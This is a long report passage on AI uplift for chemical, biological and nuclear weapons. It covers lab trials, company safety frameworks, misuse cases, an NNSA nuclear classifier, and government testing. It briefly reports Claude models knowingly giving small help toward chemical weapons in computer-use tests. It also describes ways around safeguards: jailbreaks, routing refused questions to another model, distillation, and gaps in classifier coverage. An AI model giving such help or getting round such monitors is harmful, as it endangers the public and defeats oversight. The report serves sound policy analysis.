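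The red button was a case of bad advice, which may also explain much of the Active Site result. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) presents an analysis by SecureBio and the research organisation RAND of participants' conversations with the models. It found that the 2025 models often gave incorrect advice and that 2026 models are more accurate. Hong and colleagues had seen signs of incorrect advice in the DNA task, where the AI group asked for materials sooner than the internet group but was no quicker to ask for the right ones.

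In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) of SecureBio also doubt that inexperience is much of a barrier, arguing that the simplest route to biological misuse needs only basic laboratory skills. The trial partly supports them, because more than half of the internet group learned without a teacher to keep human cells alive. But only nine of 153 people managed all three core tasks, so learning several basic skills in eight weeks is evidently hard.

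Automation could make manual skill less important. *ABC-Bench* (2026) tests models on multi-step tasks that combine biology and software, and the leading models match or beat experts. In a real laboratory, OpenAI's o4-mini-high wrote and ran instructions for a liquid-handling robot, which assembled DNA. This bypasses some of the handwork the novices failed at, but it still requires a robot, materials and someone to look after them.

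Repeating the Active Site trial with 2026 models would best separate the two explanations, but nobody appears to have published such a trial by early December 2026. More accurate advice should help novices, but nobody has measured how much it helps in a laboratory.

### What forecasters expected

The result surprised most people who had tried to predict it. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 30 "superforecasters" (people with a record of accurate predictions), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists for the Forecasting Research Institute. The median respondent expected 12% of the internet group and 27% of the AI group to finish. In the AI group, 27% would have been about 21 people, but four finished.

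Virologists were the least accurate, with median forecasts of 30% and 40%. Superforecasters were the most accurate, at 8% and 16%. The samples were small, so this is not strong evidence that forecasting skill is more useful than knowledge of virology. Still, the virologists' error should worry regulators who plan to rely on expert judgment when there is no trial. The virologists overestimated how well novices would do even without AI, perhaps because they had forgotten how hard the work is to learn.

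Parry and colleagues also asked how likely it was that human action, deliberate or accidental, would cause a disease outbreak in 2028 with at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage. Of the 65 people who answered again after seeing the results, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Respondents' median estimate was 0.7% if a repeat were to find that 25% finished with AI and 5% without.

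They did not expect that to happen soon. Their median forecast for the AI group was 7% in a 2026 repeat and 11% in 2030. These forecasts may be too low, because most forecasters have underestimated how fast models improve on written tests, and a group whose last forecast was too high may overcorrect.

### Novices or trained biologists

Some biosecurity writers think the trials should test trained biologists instead of novices. A trained biologist knows what to ask and can spot a bad answer, so a better model should help experts before it helps novices. If so, a regulator who waits for novices to succeed would learn of the danger late. Past attackers also often had scientific training. Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that released sarin on the Tokyo subway in 1995, had members with science degrees, and the FBI attributed the 2001 anthrax letters to a US Army biodefence researcher.

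The case for studying novices is that there are so many of them. The United States has more than 300 million people and perhaps 200,000 with doctorates in biology, a ratio of about 1,500 to one. If the same share of each group wanted to commit mass murder, experts would be the greater danger only if each expert were more than 1,500 times as likely as a novice to succeed. That is quite possible while a novice's chance is close to zero, but it becomes less likely as AI raises that chance. The assumption of equal intent is doubtful, given who carried out past attacks.

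Trials need to measure different things for novices and experts. For novices, the concern is whether AI lets them do something they could not otherwise do. Experts can already do much of the work, so a trial would have to measure whether AI saves them time, gets them past a particular obstacle or helps them design something new. The September review also notes that uplift may depend on how much the user already knows.

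Trials with experts are harder to run because experts' skills vary more than novices' do, from those of a recent graduate to those of a professor of virology. Researchers can address this by having each expert do two similar tasks, one with AI and one without, and comparing that person's results. METR adds that expert teams are difficult to recruit, that success in original research is hard to define, and that dangerous topics need closer supervision. It wants researchers to start piloting such studies now. People with some training, such as biology graduates who have never worked on viruses, may be the most useful group to study next, since they are far more numerous than specialists and better able than novices to use what a model tells them.

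### Results that arrive after the next model

Hong and colleagues published their results on 18 February 2026, almost six months after the last session. By then OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex and Anthropic had released Claude Opus 4.6, so the models in the trial were no longer the best available. The models had also changed during the trial. The AI group received GPT-5 on 7 August 2025 and Claude Opus 4.1 on 18 August, four days before the end. The analysis attributing the results to bad advice came out in November 2026, more than 14 months after participants received that advice.

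A researcher who helped run the trial explains in METR's account why a faster version would be difficult. Four people worked on it full-time for more than a year, designing tasks, obtaining ethics approval and recruiting participants. AI companies typically have a few days to a few weeks between the end of training and a planned release. The trial cost $1.9 million, which METR considers comparable to the cost of leading biology tests, so it sees skilled staff as a bigger constraint than money.

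Romero-Severson and colleagues also conclude that nobody can run such a trial for every release. They suggest running a few large ones, identifying exactly where AI helps, and using those findings to design quick tests for later models. METR proposes trials about twice a year to check whether the written tests still predict anything useful. Between trials, companies would release models based on the written tests, and they would tighten safeguards if a trial's results were worse than expected.

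This works only if a few months of extra risk are tolerable and the company can still change the model after release, which rules out open-weight models. The company also needs safeguards that are ready to use. Classifiers for weapons-related requests probably took teams of engineers months to build, so METR advises companies to develop them before a trial shows they are needed.

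## Company safety thresholds and what they have caught

An AI company usually has to decide whether to release a model long before a laboratory trial could measure how much it helps a novice. Since 2023, the leading companies have made this decision under safety frameworks, which are written policies that set out in advance the safeguards each dangerous skill requires. These frameworks were the first working rules on AI and weapons of mass destruction. The companies wrote them without needing legislation, and they also interpret them and can change them.

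### From threshold to release decision

Anthropic published the first framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. Anthropic (2026) describes its core as a set of if-then commitments for risks that did not yet exist but could emerge quickly. If a model exceeded a stated capability level, the company had to apply stricter safeguards.

1. The company sets a threshold, such as Anthropic's CB-1 for known weapons. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, gives a science degree as an example of a basic technical background and covers only weapons capable of catastrophic damage.
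2. Staff test the model. They start with automated tests and, where those leave doubt, bring in outside experts or run trials with human participants.
3. If the model reaches the threshold, or the company cannot show that it falls short, stronger safeguards apply. Anthropic called its sets of safeguards AI Safety Levels (ASLs). ASL-2 was the baseline, and ASL-3 added classifiers and tighter security against theft.
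4. Senior managers decide on release. At Anthropic, the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer have the final say. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of outside trustees that helps choose the board.

In its original policy, Anthropic also promised to pause development and release if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by GovAI, an AI governance research centre.

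### The risk Anthropic could not rule out

On 22 May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, its first model under ASL-3, and a smaller model, Claude Sonnet 4, under ASL-2.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) gives the evidence for treating Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 differently. In one trial, participants had two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon, and the consultancy Deloitte graded the plans. People with only the internet scored 25% on average. Those who had Opus 4 without safeguards scored 63% (2.53 times as much), and those who had Sonnet 4 scored 42% (1.7 times). Anthropic had set the ASL-3 threshold at 2.8 times.

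Opus 4 was therefore below the threshold, but not clearly, because a ratio of 2.8 would have meant a score of 70% and the margin of error on Opus 4's score ran from 50% to 76%. Sonnet 4's range, 31% to 53%, was entirely below 70%. Every plan written with Opus 4 still contained critical failures. Deloitte's biosecurity staff, who questioned the model for three days, found that it substantially increased the risk at some stages but made errors that would stop many attackers.

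Anthropic applied the stronger safeguards without first showing that the model was dangerous. A regulator normally has to show that a product causes harm before restricting it, but here the company had to show that the model was safe enough to go without the stronger safeguards. Anthropic has since required ASL-3 for any model at least as capable as Opus 4, and runs its expensive trials only on weaker models that might qualify for lighter safeguards. This saves time, but the trial result in the February report on Claude Opus 4.6 actually comes from Opus 4, a much weaker model.

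Under ASL-3, classifiers check requests and answers in real time. Training a model to refuse is not enough, because many publicly known jailbreaks (techniques for getting around refusals) work on most models. Anthropic pays outside testers up to $45,000 for a new jailbreak that works across the whole subject, and more than 100 testers take part each month. In 2025 the company predicted that a highly effective public jailbreak would be available on no more than one day in every five to ten. By February 2026 it knew of no such public jailbreak, but testers had found some privately, and Anthropic took longer than it had hoped to fix them.

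Some customers can use the models without these classifiers. One life sciences company may have up to 10,000 such exemptions, and US government staff with security clearances use a separate version on classified networks.

The protection against theft does not extend to state-backed attackers or sophisticated insiders. Anthropic's (2026) change log for the policy shows that the company widened this exclusion on 14 May 2025, eight days before it released Opus 4. Until then it had explicitly excluded only highly sophisticated insiders whom a state had compromised.

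### OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the Seoul commitments

OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework in December 2023. Under the 2025 version, OpenAI rates a model High in biology and chemistry if it could give someone with a basic technical background meaningfully more help in creating a known threat than the tools available in 2021. The next rating, Critical, is for a model that could help an expert create a highly dangerous new threat. OpenAI first applied the High rating in July 2025, to ChatGPT agent, as a precaution because it had no definitive evidence that the model met the threshold. Its newest model, GPT-6.2 Astra, is also rated High in both subjects.

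Google DeepMind's May 2024 Frontier Safety Framework defines "critical capability levels" at which a model without extra safeguards could create a heightened risk of severe harm. The company sets alert thresholds somewhat lower so that it has time to prepare. In August 2025 it reported that Gemini 2.5 Deep Think had reached the alert threshold for CBRN weapons, and it added safeguards as a precaution.

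Between May and August 2025, all three companies strengthened their safeguards, although none had shown that its model could help a novice build a weapon from start to finish. The Active Site trial later found no significant benefit to novices, but it was small and its results came out months after the companies had to decide, so it does not show that the precautions were a mistake.

Sixteen companies, including these three, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the Seoul summit in May 2024. They agreed to publish frameworks by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, and to define thresholds at which risks would become intolerable. They also agreed not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. The commitments carried no penalties, and no inspector checked whether companies kept them.

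### What version 3.0 changed

Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026. It judged that the old version had succeeded in some ways, because it had led the company to build better classifiers, other companies had adopted similar frameworks, and California, New York and the European Union had begun to require them.

But the thresholds had not produced agreement about the risk. Anthropic's models passed most of the quick biology tests, and these results neither ruled out the danger nor proved it, which the company calls a "zone of ambiguity". The uncertainty was enough to justify precautions inside the company, but Anthropic had a weak case for asking competitors or governments to act.

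The company had also written requirements that it doubted it could meet alone. The research organisation RAND describes a security level, SL5, that would stop the most capable state hackers. RAND considers SL5 "currently not possible" and expects that reaching it would require help from national security agencies.

Version 3.0 therefore separates what Anthropic plans to do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. For models that could help create novel weapons, the company plans protections at least as strong as ASL-3 across a wider range of uses. It recommends a much stricter standard for the industry, under which even well-resourced attackers would be unlikely to jailbreak a model reliably or cause a catastrophe with a stolen one. Anthropic says it cannot commit to the industry standard unilaterally.

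Anthropic has dropped its promise to pause. *The World Has Arms Control Regimes* (Sofi, 2026) quotes the company's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, as saying that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Anthropic later clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it sees fit, but a company can have that freedom without promising anything. The change is hard to reconcile with the commitment not to deploy that Anthropic signed in Seoul, which did not depend on what competitors did.

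In return, the new policy requires more disclosure. Anthropic now publishes a roadmap of nonbinding safety goals and publicly grades its progress toward them. It also publishes a report on the risks of all its models every three to six months.

### Known weapons and novel weapons

The February risk report, the first under this policy, leaves out radiological and nuclear weapons, which depend more on materials than on knowledge. Anthropic does work with the US Department of Energy on nuclear risks, including on a nuclear classifier. For chemical and biological weapons, Anthropic describes two threat models, or accounts of who might do what with a model's help.

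The known-weapons threat is that individuals or small groups with modest resources use a model to make a weapon that already exists. Anthropic expects this process to take months and dozens of questions, so it concentrates on jailbreaks that work repeatedly and preserve the quality of the answers. If an attacker could get most of the help in a single session, the safeguards would still reduce the risk, but the company would be less confident in them. Anthropic rated the risk from the known-weapons threat "very low but not negligible".

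In the novel-weapons threat, a better-funded team with expert members designs something worse than any known weapon. Anthropic considered this less likely but potentially more destructive, and rated the risk low "with substantial uncertainty". Opus 4.6 scored 60% on a test of creative biology on which people with doctorates scored 14%. But when experts with doctorates used the model to plan the reconstruction of a difficult virus, their protocols averaged 5.6 critical failures, above the 1.8 that Anthropic had decided beforehand would rule out the danger.

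That margin had shrunk by June 2026, when Anthropic called its finding that Mythos 5 fell short of the novel-weapons threshold "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* says the company deliberately launched the public version with almost all biology questions blocked. In September Anthropic again found that its newest model, Mythos 5.1, fell short, "with some uncertainty". According to the test report that Mowshowitz quotes, graders estimated in November that the reports teams had produced with Mythos 5.2 would have taken 15 working days to reproduce without the model, up from 8.4 for Claude Opus 5.5. Anthropic decided that this did not meet the threshold either.

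The July policy makes the novel-weapons threshold more precise. A model meets the threshold if a team with millions of dollars and recent graduates of top doctoral programmes could use the model to complete work that would otherwise require one of a few hundred leading specialists. The baseline is a world with only the best AI models of 2023, and OpenAI similarly uses the tools of 2021. Without a fixed baseline, a company could compare each model with the last one and find only a small increase every time.

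### Five biological cases

The September 2026 misuse report from Anthropic describes five cases in which scientists used its models for potentially dangerous biology.

- A classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application to make the chikungunya virus, which mosquitoes spread, more transmissible and better at evading immunity. The applicants appeared to be civilians, but the work was to take place at a military research institute.
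- A researcher spent weeks planning experiments on how bird flu adapts to mammals.
- The smallpox-family grant application, which the classifiers allowed, came from one of more than a dozen customers of the same reseller.
- A researcher built a catalogue of venom compounds and a system for designing new ones. The stated purpose was to develop painkillers and other medicines, but some of the compounds cause paralysis.
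- A researcher redesigned toxins for a national programme and asked Claude to keep the descriptions vague in progress reports.

After Anthropic blocked the chikungunya request, it traced the request to a platform serving dozens of life scientists in countries where Anthropic does not offer its models. The platform's developer had set it up so that questions Claude refused went to a competitor's model. Anthropic's threshold covered only its own models, so the refusal did not stop the project.

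The bird flu case is closer to what the framework's designers intended. Classifiers on Anthropic's stronger models block this kind of work, so the researcher used Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic had left both at ASL-2 because it judged them too weak to add much risk, and it estimates that they gave mostly clerical help.

The classifiers largely did not interfere with the venom and toxin projects. Anthropic had designed them to keep novices away from known weapons, but the people on these projects were trained scientists working on new compounds. All five cases involved working scientists, several of them with state support, rather than the lone amateur whom ASL-3 was mainly meant to stop. Anthropic chose which cases to publish, so they may not be typical, but they suggest that a threshold based on novices misses an important group of users.

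Anthropic banned the accounts without knowing whether the research was legitimate. In the venom and toxin cases, it said this was because the users had broken its rules on where customers may use Claude. A company can establish that from technical records. To judge the purpose of the research, it would need to know whether the institute had a secret weapons programme, who would receive the results, and perhaps what the scientists had not been told. An intelligence service might know some of this, but it might never have seen the toxin researcher's progress reports, which Anthropic thinks contained information useful for defence.

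Anthropic shared findings from the chikungunya case with governments and other AI companies. It withheld the names of the scientists, institutions and countries from the public because identifying them could expose people to harm. Readers therefore cannot check Anthropic's interpretation of the case.

Safeguards also do not carry over when another company copies a model's skills through distillation, which means training one model on the answers of a stronger one. Anthropic attributes unauthorised distillation campaigns to seven Chinese companies, and traced more than 151 million exchanges between May and July 2026 to one of them, Alibaba. Another of the seven, Zhipu, had signed the Seoul commitments. Anthropic's research found that a distilled model can gain dangerous biological skills even if the copied answers contain little biology.

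### Companies as their own judges

Sofi compares the weapons specialists at Anthropic and OpenAI to the inspectors who verify arms control treaties. Unlike the inspectors, who answer to governments, the specialists answer to a chief executive who competes in a market and can overrule or dismiss them.

Anthropic's rules on outside review support this criticism. The policy requires an external review only if a model can automate AI research and the public report omits information that an outside researcher would need. Reaching either weapons threshold does not by itself trigger a review. The Long-Term Benefit Trust has been able to request one since April 2026, but it did not do so for the August report (Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Risk Report*). Other outsiders have to rely on what the company publishes. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination* used published material to examine Anthropic's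 September assessment of Mythos 5.1, and found that the newest automated test for novel weapons dated from the May 2026 test report on Claude Opus 4.8.

The main argument for letting companies judge is that they can act sooner than regulators and know more about their models. Anthropic had ASL-3 in place seven months before California's disclosure law took effect. It also loosened Fable 5's biology blocks within two months of launch, as Constantin reported, while a public agency might have needed longer than that just to collect comments.

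Companies sometimes disclose their own failures, too. In October 2024 Anthropic admitted that it had finished one round of tests three days late and that some tests had left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability. It responded to the missed deadline by extending the interval between tests from three months to six. It sensibly argued that rushing makes tests worse, but an outside regulator might still have asked for good tests on the original schedule.

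### Commitments that can be loosened

Anthropic made its policy less demanding by lengthening the testing interval, widening the security exclusion and dropping its promise to pause. It also revised the novel-weapons threshold on 26 May 2026, two weeks before it launched Mythos 5. The July text is broader than the February report on this point, because it covers weapons with effects comparable to COVID-19, while the report described damage far beyond that. So the revision does not show that the company lowered its standard, although the timing looks bad. No outside body had to approve any of these changes, which is a weakness.

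Some changes are desirable, such as the narrower biology blocks on Fable 5 and the clearer definition of the novel-weapons threshold. A regulator could allow these changes but require the company to justify them before they take effect.

Anthropic says it dropped the pause because a company that waits loses ground to rivals that do not, which is the trap described earlier. GovAI, as Sofi quotes it, concludes that by this logic Anthropic should push harder for regulation, and finds that its efforts lag behind. The criticism is fair because, if a company can be cautious only when its competitors are, a voluntary policy will weaken as competition increases.

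Liability gives companies some reason to keep their safety promises. Someone harmed by a model could argue that its developer was negligent if it ignored its own published safeguards, and US consumer protection law prohibits deceptive claims. But a specific promise is easier to enforce than a non-binding goal, so fear of lawsuits may encourage companies to promise less.

### Chemical weapons get less testing

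Anthropic says it puts pandemics first because an infectious agent can spread from a single release, whereas an attacker would probably need many chemical attacks to cause comparable harm, and the authorities could detect the early ones. That justifies giving chemical weapons lower priority, but they can still kill many people without causing a global catastrophe. Sofi argues that they are also more accessible to a motivated attacker than a pandemic, and that companies rarely publish tests of whether their models could assist a chemical attack.

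The February risk report supports this. It assesses "chemical and biological" weapons, but all the tests in its table for known weapons are biological. The eight forbidden questions that Anthropic gives to outside jailbreak testers are also all biological. The company has therefore published much less evidence that its classifiers would stop someone seeking a nerve agent than someone seeking a biological weapon.

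Axios' *Claude could be misused for "heinous crimes," Anthropic warns* reports that Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 sometimes knowingly gave small amounts of help towards developing chemical weapons in tests where they operated a computer. Anthropic has since advertised for a policy manager with at least five years' experience in defence against chemical weapons or explosives, whose job would include designing such tests.

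## The nuclear classifier and the case for sharing classified knowledge

A company that knows too little about chemical weapons can hire a specialist, but this is not enough for nuclear weapons, because US law keeps much of what a tester would need to know inside the government. Anthropic therefore worked with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the US Department of Energy that maintains the country's nuclear weapons, on a classifier that identifies conversations about building a nuclear weapon. The classifier is the strongest working example so far of government and industry combining their knowledge. Anthropic offers it as a blueprint, and one former defence official wants a permanent body to do similar work across all CBRN weapons.

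### Information that is secret from the start

In the United States, nuclear weapons information can be secret without an official classifying it, unlike most government information. FAS's *Security Classification of Information* explains that Congress carried the Manhattan Project's strict controls over into the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which created a category called Restricted Data. The present definition, given in DOE's *Restricted Data*, comes from the 1954 version of the act. It covers the design, manufacture and use of atomic weapons, the production of special nuclear material (chiefly plutonium and enriched uranium), and the use of that material to produce energy. It excludes anything the government has declassified.

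Information in this category is secret from the moment anyone creates it. Zhang and Henderson, in *AI “Born Secret”?*, give the example of John Aristotle Phillips, a Princeton undergraduate who designed a bomb on paper in 1976 using only public sources. The government classified his work. In 1979 it sued *The Progressive*, a magazine, to stop an article on how the hydrogen bomb works. The writer, Howard Morland, had relied on interviews and public material, but the government argued that the article was dangerous because it brought certain concepts together for the first time. A judge granted a preliminary injunction. The government dropped the case some months later, after others had published similar material, so no appeals court ruled on the question.

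A language model also combines scattered public facts, which causes two problems for a company that wants to test one. First, grading the model's answers requires someone who knows the right ones. Second, for the most important questions, those people hold security clearances, and federal employees and contractors commit an offence under *42 USC 2277* (reproduced by OpenJurist) if they knowingly pass Restricted Data to anyone without authorisation.

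The other problem is that if the model is right, its answer may be Restricted Data, and an employee who emails it to a colleague may be communicating it illegally. The maximum sentence is ten years if the sender has reason to believe that someone will use the information to injure the United States or benefit a foreign nation, according to FindLaw's *Communication of Restricted Data*. If the sender intends that result, the maximum is life imprisonment, according to govinfo's *Communication of Restricted Data*.

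Honest testers have no such intent, and a prosecution seems unlikely. But Zhang and Henderson point out that the judge in the *Progressive* case more or less assumed "reason to believe" once the government had shown the information was dangerous. A prosecutor could cite AI companies' public warnings that their models may pose nuclear risks. On that reading, the law would penalise companies for being frank about danger. The ruling binds no other court, so Zhang and Henderson probably go too far in seeing a "high chance" of liability for a model that only synthesises public sources. Still, a company working alone can safely check a model's textbook physics, but not whether the model has gone beyond it.

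### Building the classifier

NNSA staff began red teaming Claude 3 Sonnet in a top-secret environment in April 2024, according to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024). Red teaming means deliberately trying to make a system misbehave. Anthropic believed that no one had used a frontier model in such a setting before. The pilot later moved on to Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

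Anthropic's *Nuclear safeguards for AI* describes how the two organisations divided the work of building a defence after a year of red teaming. NNSA used what it had learned to write a list of indicators that separate worrying conversations about weapons from harmless ones about nuclear energy, medicine or policy. It wrote the list at a classification level that Anthropic's staff could see, so Anthropic received some of the experts' conclusions without the secret knowledge behind them. Anthropic's engineers then turned the list into a classifier that works in real time.

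NNSA could not reveal its secrets and Anthropic did not want to hand over its users' conversations, so they tested the classifier on artificial examples. NNSA supplied some sample prompts, and Anthropic used them to generate more than 300 others (the figure is from FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*). Anthropic ran these through the classifier, NNSA checked the labels, and they repeated the process to make the classifier more precise.

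They announced the result on 21 August 2025 (Axios, *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats*, 2025), sixteen months after the first tests. That is fast for a federal agency, but by then Anthropic had released several more capable models, including the first it placed under ASL-3.

### What the accuracy figures mean

In the test, the classifier caught 94.8% of the prompts about nuclear weapons and wrongly flagged none of the harmless ones. Overall, 96.2% of its labels were correct. These three figures also reveal how the test set was made up. If h is the share of harmful prompts, and every error was a missed harmful prompt, then

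h × (1 − 0.948) = 1 − 0.962,

so h is about 0.73. With roughly 300 prompts, about 220 were harmful and 80 harmless, and the classifier missed 11 or 12 of the harmful ones.

Eighty harmless prompts are too few to establish that false alarms are rare. A classifier that wrongly flagged 3.7% of harmless conversations would still have a one-in-twenty chance of flagging none of the 80. Even a low false-alarm rate matters because dangerous conversations are so uncommon. If ten of 100,000 conversations touching on nuclear subjects were dangerous, the classifier would catch nine or ten. If it also flagged 1% of the harmless ones, it would produce about 1,000 false alarms, and only about one flag in a hundred would be correct.

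Some flags on real traffic were false alarms. Anthropic reports that when events in the Middle East put nuclear weapons in the news, the classifier flagged conversations that only discussed those events. A second tool, which summarises flagged conversations in groups, identified these as harmless. It is therefore better to treat a flag as a reason for closer review than as proof of misuse.

Dangerous conversations that the classifier misses are harder to count, since nobody knows how many there were in total. Anthropic reports that the classifier caught some of the company's own red teamers, who did not know it was running. This is encouraging evidence that it works in practice, but the red teamers wrote deliberately alarming prompts, which a careful attacker would avoid. The artificial prompts may also differ from a real attacker's, because they came from the same source of expertise as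 the classifier.

Anthropic applied the classifier to only a percentage of Claude's traffic, and did not give the figure. Partial coverage may matter less than it seems if a weapons project needs repeated help. Suppose the classifier sees a random 10% of conversations and someone has 20 dangerous ones. The chance that it flags at least one is

1 − (1 − 0.10 × 0.948)²⁰,

or about 86%. This assumes that the conversations are independent, which is generous, because someone whose first question escapes notice will probably phrase the next one in the same way.

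In the AI Now Institute's *Anthropic has a plan*, Heidy Khlaaf, the institute's chief AI scientist and a specialist in nuclear safety, raises a more basic objection. She calls the promise that Claude will not help build a bomb "security theater", arguing that a model's abilities depend on its training data, so if Claude never saw nuclear secrets, a classifier has nothing to protect. The cases of Phillips and Morland partly answer this objection, since both reached restricted conclusions from open sources. But neither could have built a bomb without fissile material, and Anthropic's risk report leaves out nuclear weapons for much the same reason. Outsiders cannot settle the argument because neither party to the red-teaming has published the findings.

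Anthropic pledged to share its approach with other companies through the Frontier Model Forum, but they are not obliged to adopt it, and it cannot protect open-weight models. Anthropic's *Genesis Mission partnership*, about an Energy Department programme to use AI in science, cites the classifier as a reason to expand the company's work with the department. Anthropic does not appear to have published newer accuracy figures for the classifier.

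### Voluntary testing at CAISI

The classifier covers one company and one kind of weapon, while CAISI tests a wider range of models and dangers under voluntary agreements with companies. MeriTalk's *CAISI enters security testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI* dates the first two agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, to August 2024. CAISI has since renegotiated both to reflect the Trump administration's priorities. On 5 May 2026, it announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI.

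By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers often give CAISI versions with reduced or removed safeguards. Experts from other agencies contribute through the TRAINS (Testing Risks of AI for National Security) Taskforce. The agreements also allow testing in classified settings.

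This offers a way around the Restricted Data problem. An evaluator with a clearance can compare a model's answer with the classified one and tell the company only whether there is cause for concern. NIST did not break down the 40 evaluations by subject, so it is difficult to judge how often this happens. It also did not name any release that a company had delayed or changed as a result. The agreements let CAISI assess a model before release, but the company can release it regardless of the findings.

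CAISI is also small. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reports that its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart receives. Five laboratory trials like Active Site's, at $1.9 million each, would use nearly all of that budget. In April 2026 the government hired a director and fired him within days. His replacement resigned after a few months, and by November CAISI still had no permanent head. The government has also renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

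### What each side cannot see

In 2023 Rocco Casagrande, a former UN weapons inspector, carried a sealed container into the office building beside the White House. It held a dozen test tubes of ingredients that, properly assembled, could cause a deadly pandemic. Casagrande told officials that a chatbot had supplied the recipe, along with ideas about targets and weather. Hersman and Nelson use the story to show how quickly AI had lowered the barriers to such a weapon. But Casagrande had the expertise to recognise a good recipe, so the story does not show that a novice could have done the same. It is perhaps better evidence of how informally such warnings reached the government.

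Hersman and Nelson argue for partnerships because companies and governments each hold evidence the other lacks, and because companies cannot pass laws or negotiate with other countries. Missing evidence could be dangerous even when the weapon is a modest one. They warn that someone who asks about a chemical attack today may be rehearsing for a biological one, and that AI can also help people evade export controls and conceal their activities.

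Rebecca Hersman developed the argument alone in July 2026. She used to direct the Defense Threat Reduction Agency, the Pentagon's agency for countering weapons of mass destruction, and now works at GovAI. The export-control directive that had shut down Mythos 5 and Fable 5 the month before prompted her to write. In *Before the Next Mythos Moment*, Hersman (2026) calls that episode a "pickup game", in which officials and the company made up the rules as they went because they had no agreed set of facts.

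Hersman expects the next such crisis to involve biology and to be harder to manage. Cyberattacks happen every day, so defenders know roughly what to expect and already have organisations for exchanging warnings. Biological attacks are rare, and no comparable channel exists between AI companies and the government. When a model comes close to a biological threshold, she expects a period when people are very worried and share little information. Anthropic's increasingly hesitant judgments about Mythos suggest that this period may have begun.

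### The proposed AI Threat Fusion Center

Hersman wants a permanent AI Threat Fusion Center where the government and frontier companies would pool what they know. Several research organisations have made related proposals, and a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 gave agencies 120 days to build partnerships with industry. She considers the memorandum too focused on hacking and too reliant on temporary arrangements. The centre would:

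- exchange classified intelligence and sensitive company data every day;
- assess which threats are realistic, with priority for CBRN weapons;
- test frontier models in classified facilities;
- give companies a regular way to report suspicious behaviour;
- advise on whether publishing particular dual-use data would be dangerous;
- pass on warnings in a crisis.

Some of this overlaps with CAISI, which already tests models and can do so in classified settings. Hersman answers that existing bodies lack the legal authority, secure computers and highly cleared staff to handle intelligence routinely. The NNSA project supports her point, since it depended on experts and facilities that the Energy Department already had.

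A core of experts with clearances would run the centre. Companies would second some of them and could share the cost, to help the government compete with industry salaries. For most company employees, the centre would produce "tear line" reports, which are intelligence reports with the most secret parts removed. NNSA's list of indicators worked in much the same way.

Two protections are meant to make companies willing to take part. Firewalls would stop officials from using shared data for punitive regulation or law enforcement, and would keep the centre out of foreign intelligence collection. Safe harbours would reduce the legal liability of companies that share information in good faith. Companies would report dangerous prompts and answers, patterns of suspicious behaviour, and test results, but not trade secrets or user logs that identify people. Representatives of government and industry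 would govern the centre.

The firewalls could conflict with the centre's purpose. If an analyst finds that someone is trying to make a nerve agent, the obvious next step is to tell the police. Hersman wants both a rapid response to misuse and a centre isolated from domestic law enforcement, but does not explain how a warning would lead to an arrest. A rule could protect the company but not a user who is planning an attack.

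Removing identities can also hide the evidence that makes a request suspicious. In Anthropic's chikungunya case, the dangerous fact was that the work would take place at a military research institute. An intelligence service that received only an anonymous pattern of questions might be unable to connect it to a weapons programme. One compromise would be to withhold names until an analyst shows a specific reason to see them, though someone independent would need to decide whether that reason is sufficient.

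Hersman proposes starting with biology because experts largely agree that AI-enabled biological risks are coming. Biology is the most urgent place to start, but it is harder than the nuclear case. Few people have a legitimate reason to ask an AI company how to design a nuclear warhead, and one agency holds most of the expertise. By contrast, university scientists all over the world study dangerous viruses, and no American law classifies biological knowledge from the moment it is created. A list of biological indicators would therefore flag many more honest researchers than the nuclear list did.

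### Export controls, antitrust law and clearances

The centre would face legal obstacles even if everyone wanted it. Under US export-control rules, giving weapons-related information to a foreign national inside the country can count as an export, and frontier AI companies employ many foreign nationals. A company that discovers its model has produced something dangerous risks civil or criminal penalties if it reports this in the wrong way. Hersman points out that staying quiet is then safer for the company. She thinks Congress may have to change the law, and suggests the protections in the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 as a model.

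Antitrust law is a smaller problem. Competitors who meet to exchange information may attract suspicion, particularly if they also agree to delay a product. In a 2014 joint statement, the two US antitrust authorities accepted that companies can exchange information lawfully if they design the arrangement well. Companies could also send anonymised data to the centre instead of to one another. That would cover warnings about users, but it would not clearly cover an agreement to hold back a model, which is what companies in a race would most want from each other.

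Clearances take a long time to get, and only US citizens are eligible for most of them. Hersman accepts that few company employees will ever hold one. Someone without a clearance can receive a single briefing for a particular purpose, but this does not help an engineer who adjusts a classifier every week. Even a cleared employee who learns that a threshold is set too high has to persuade executives to lower it without telling them why.

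### Secrecy, capture and surveillance

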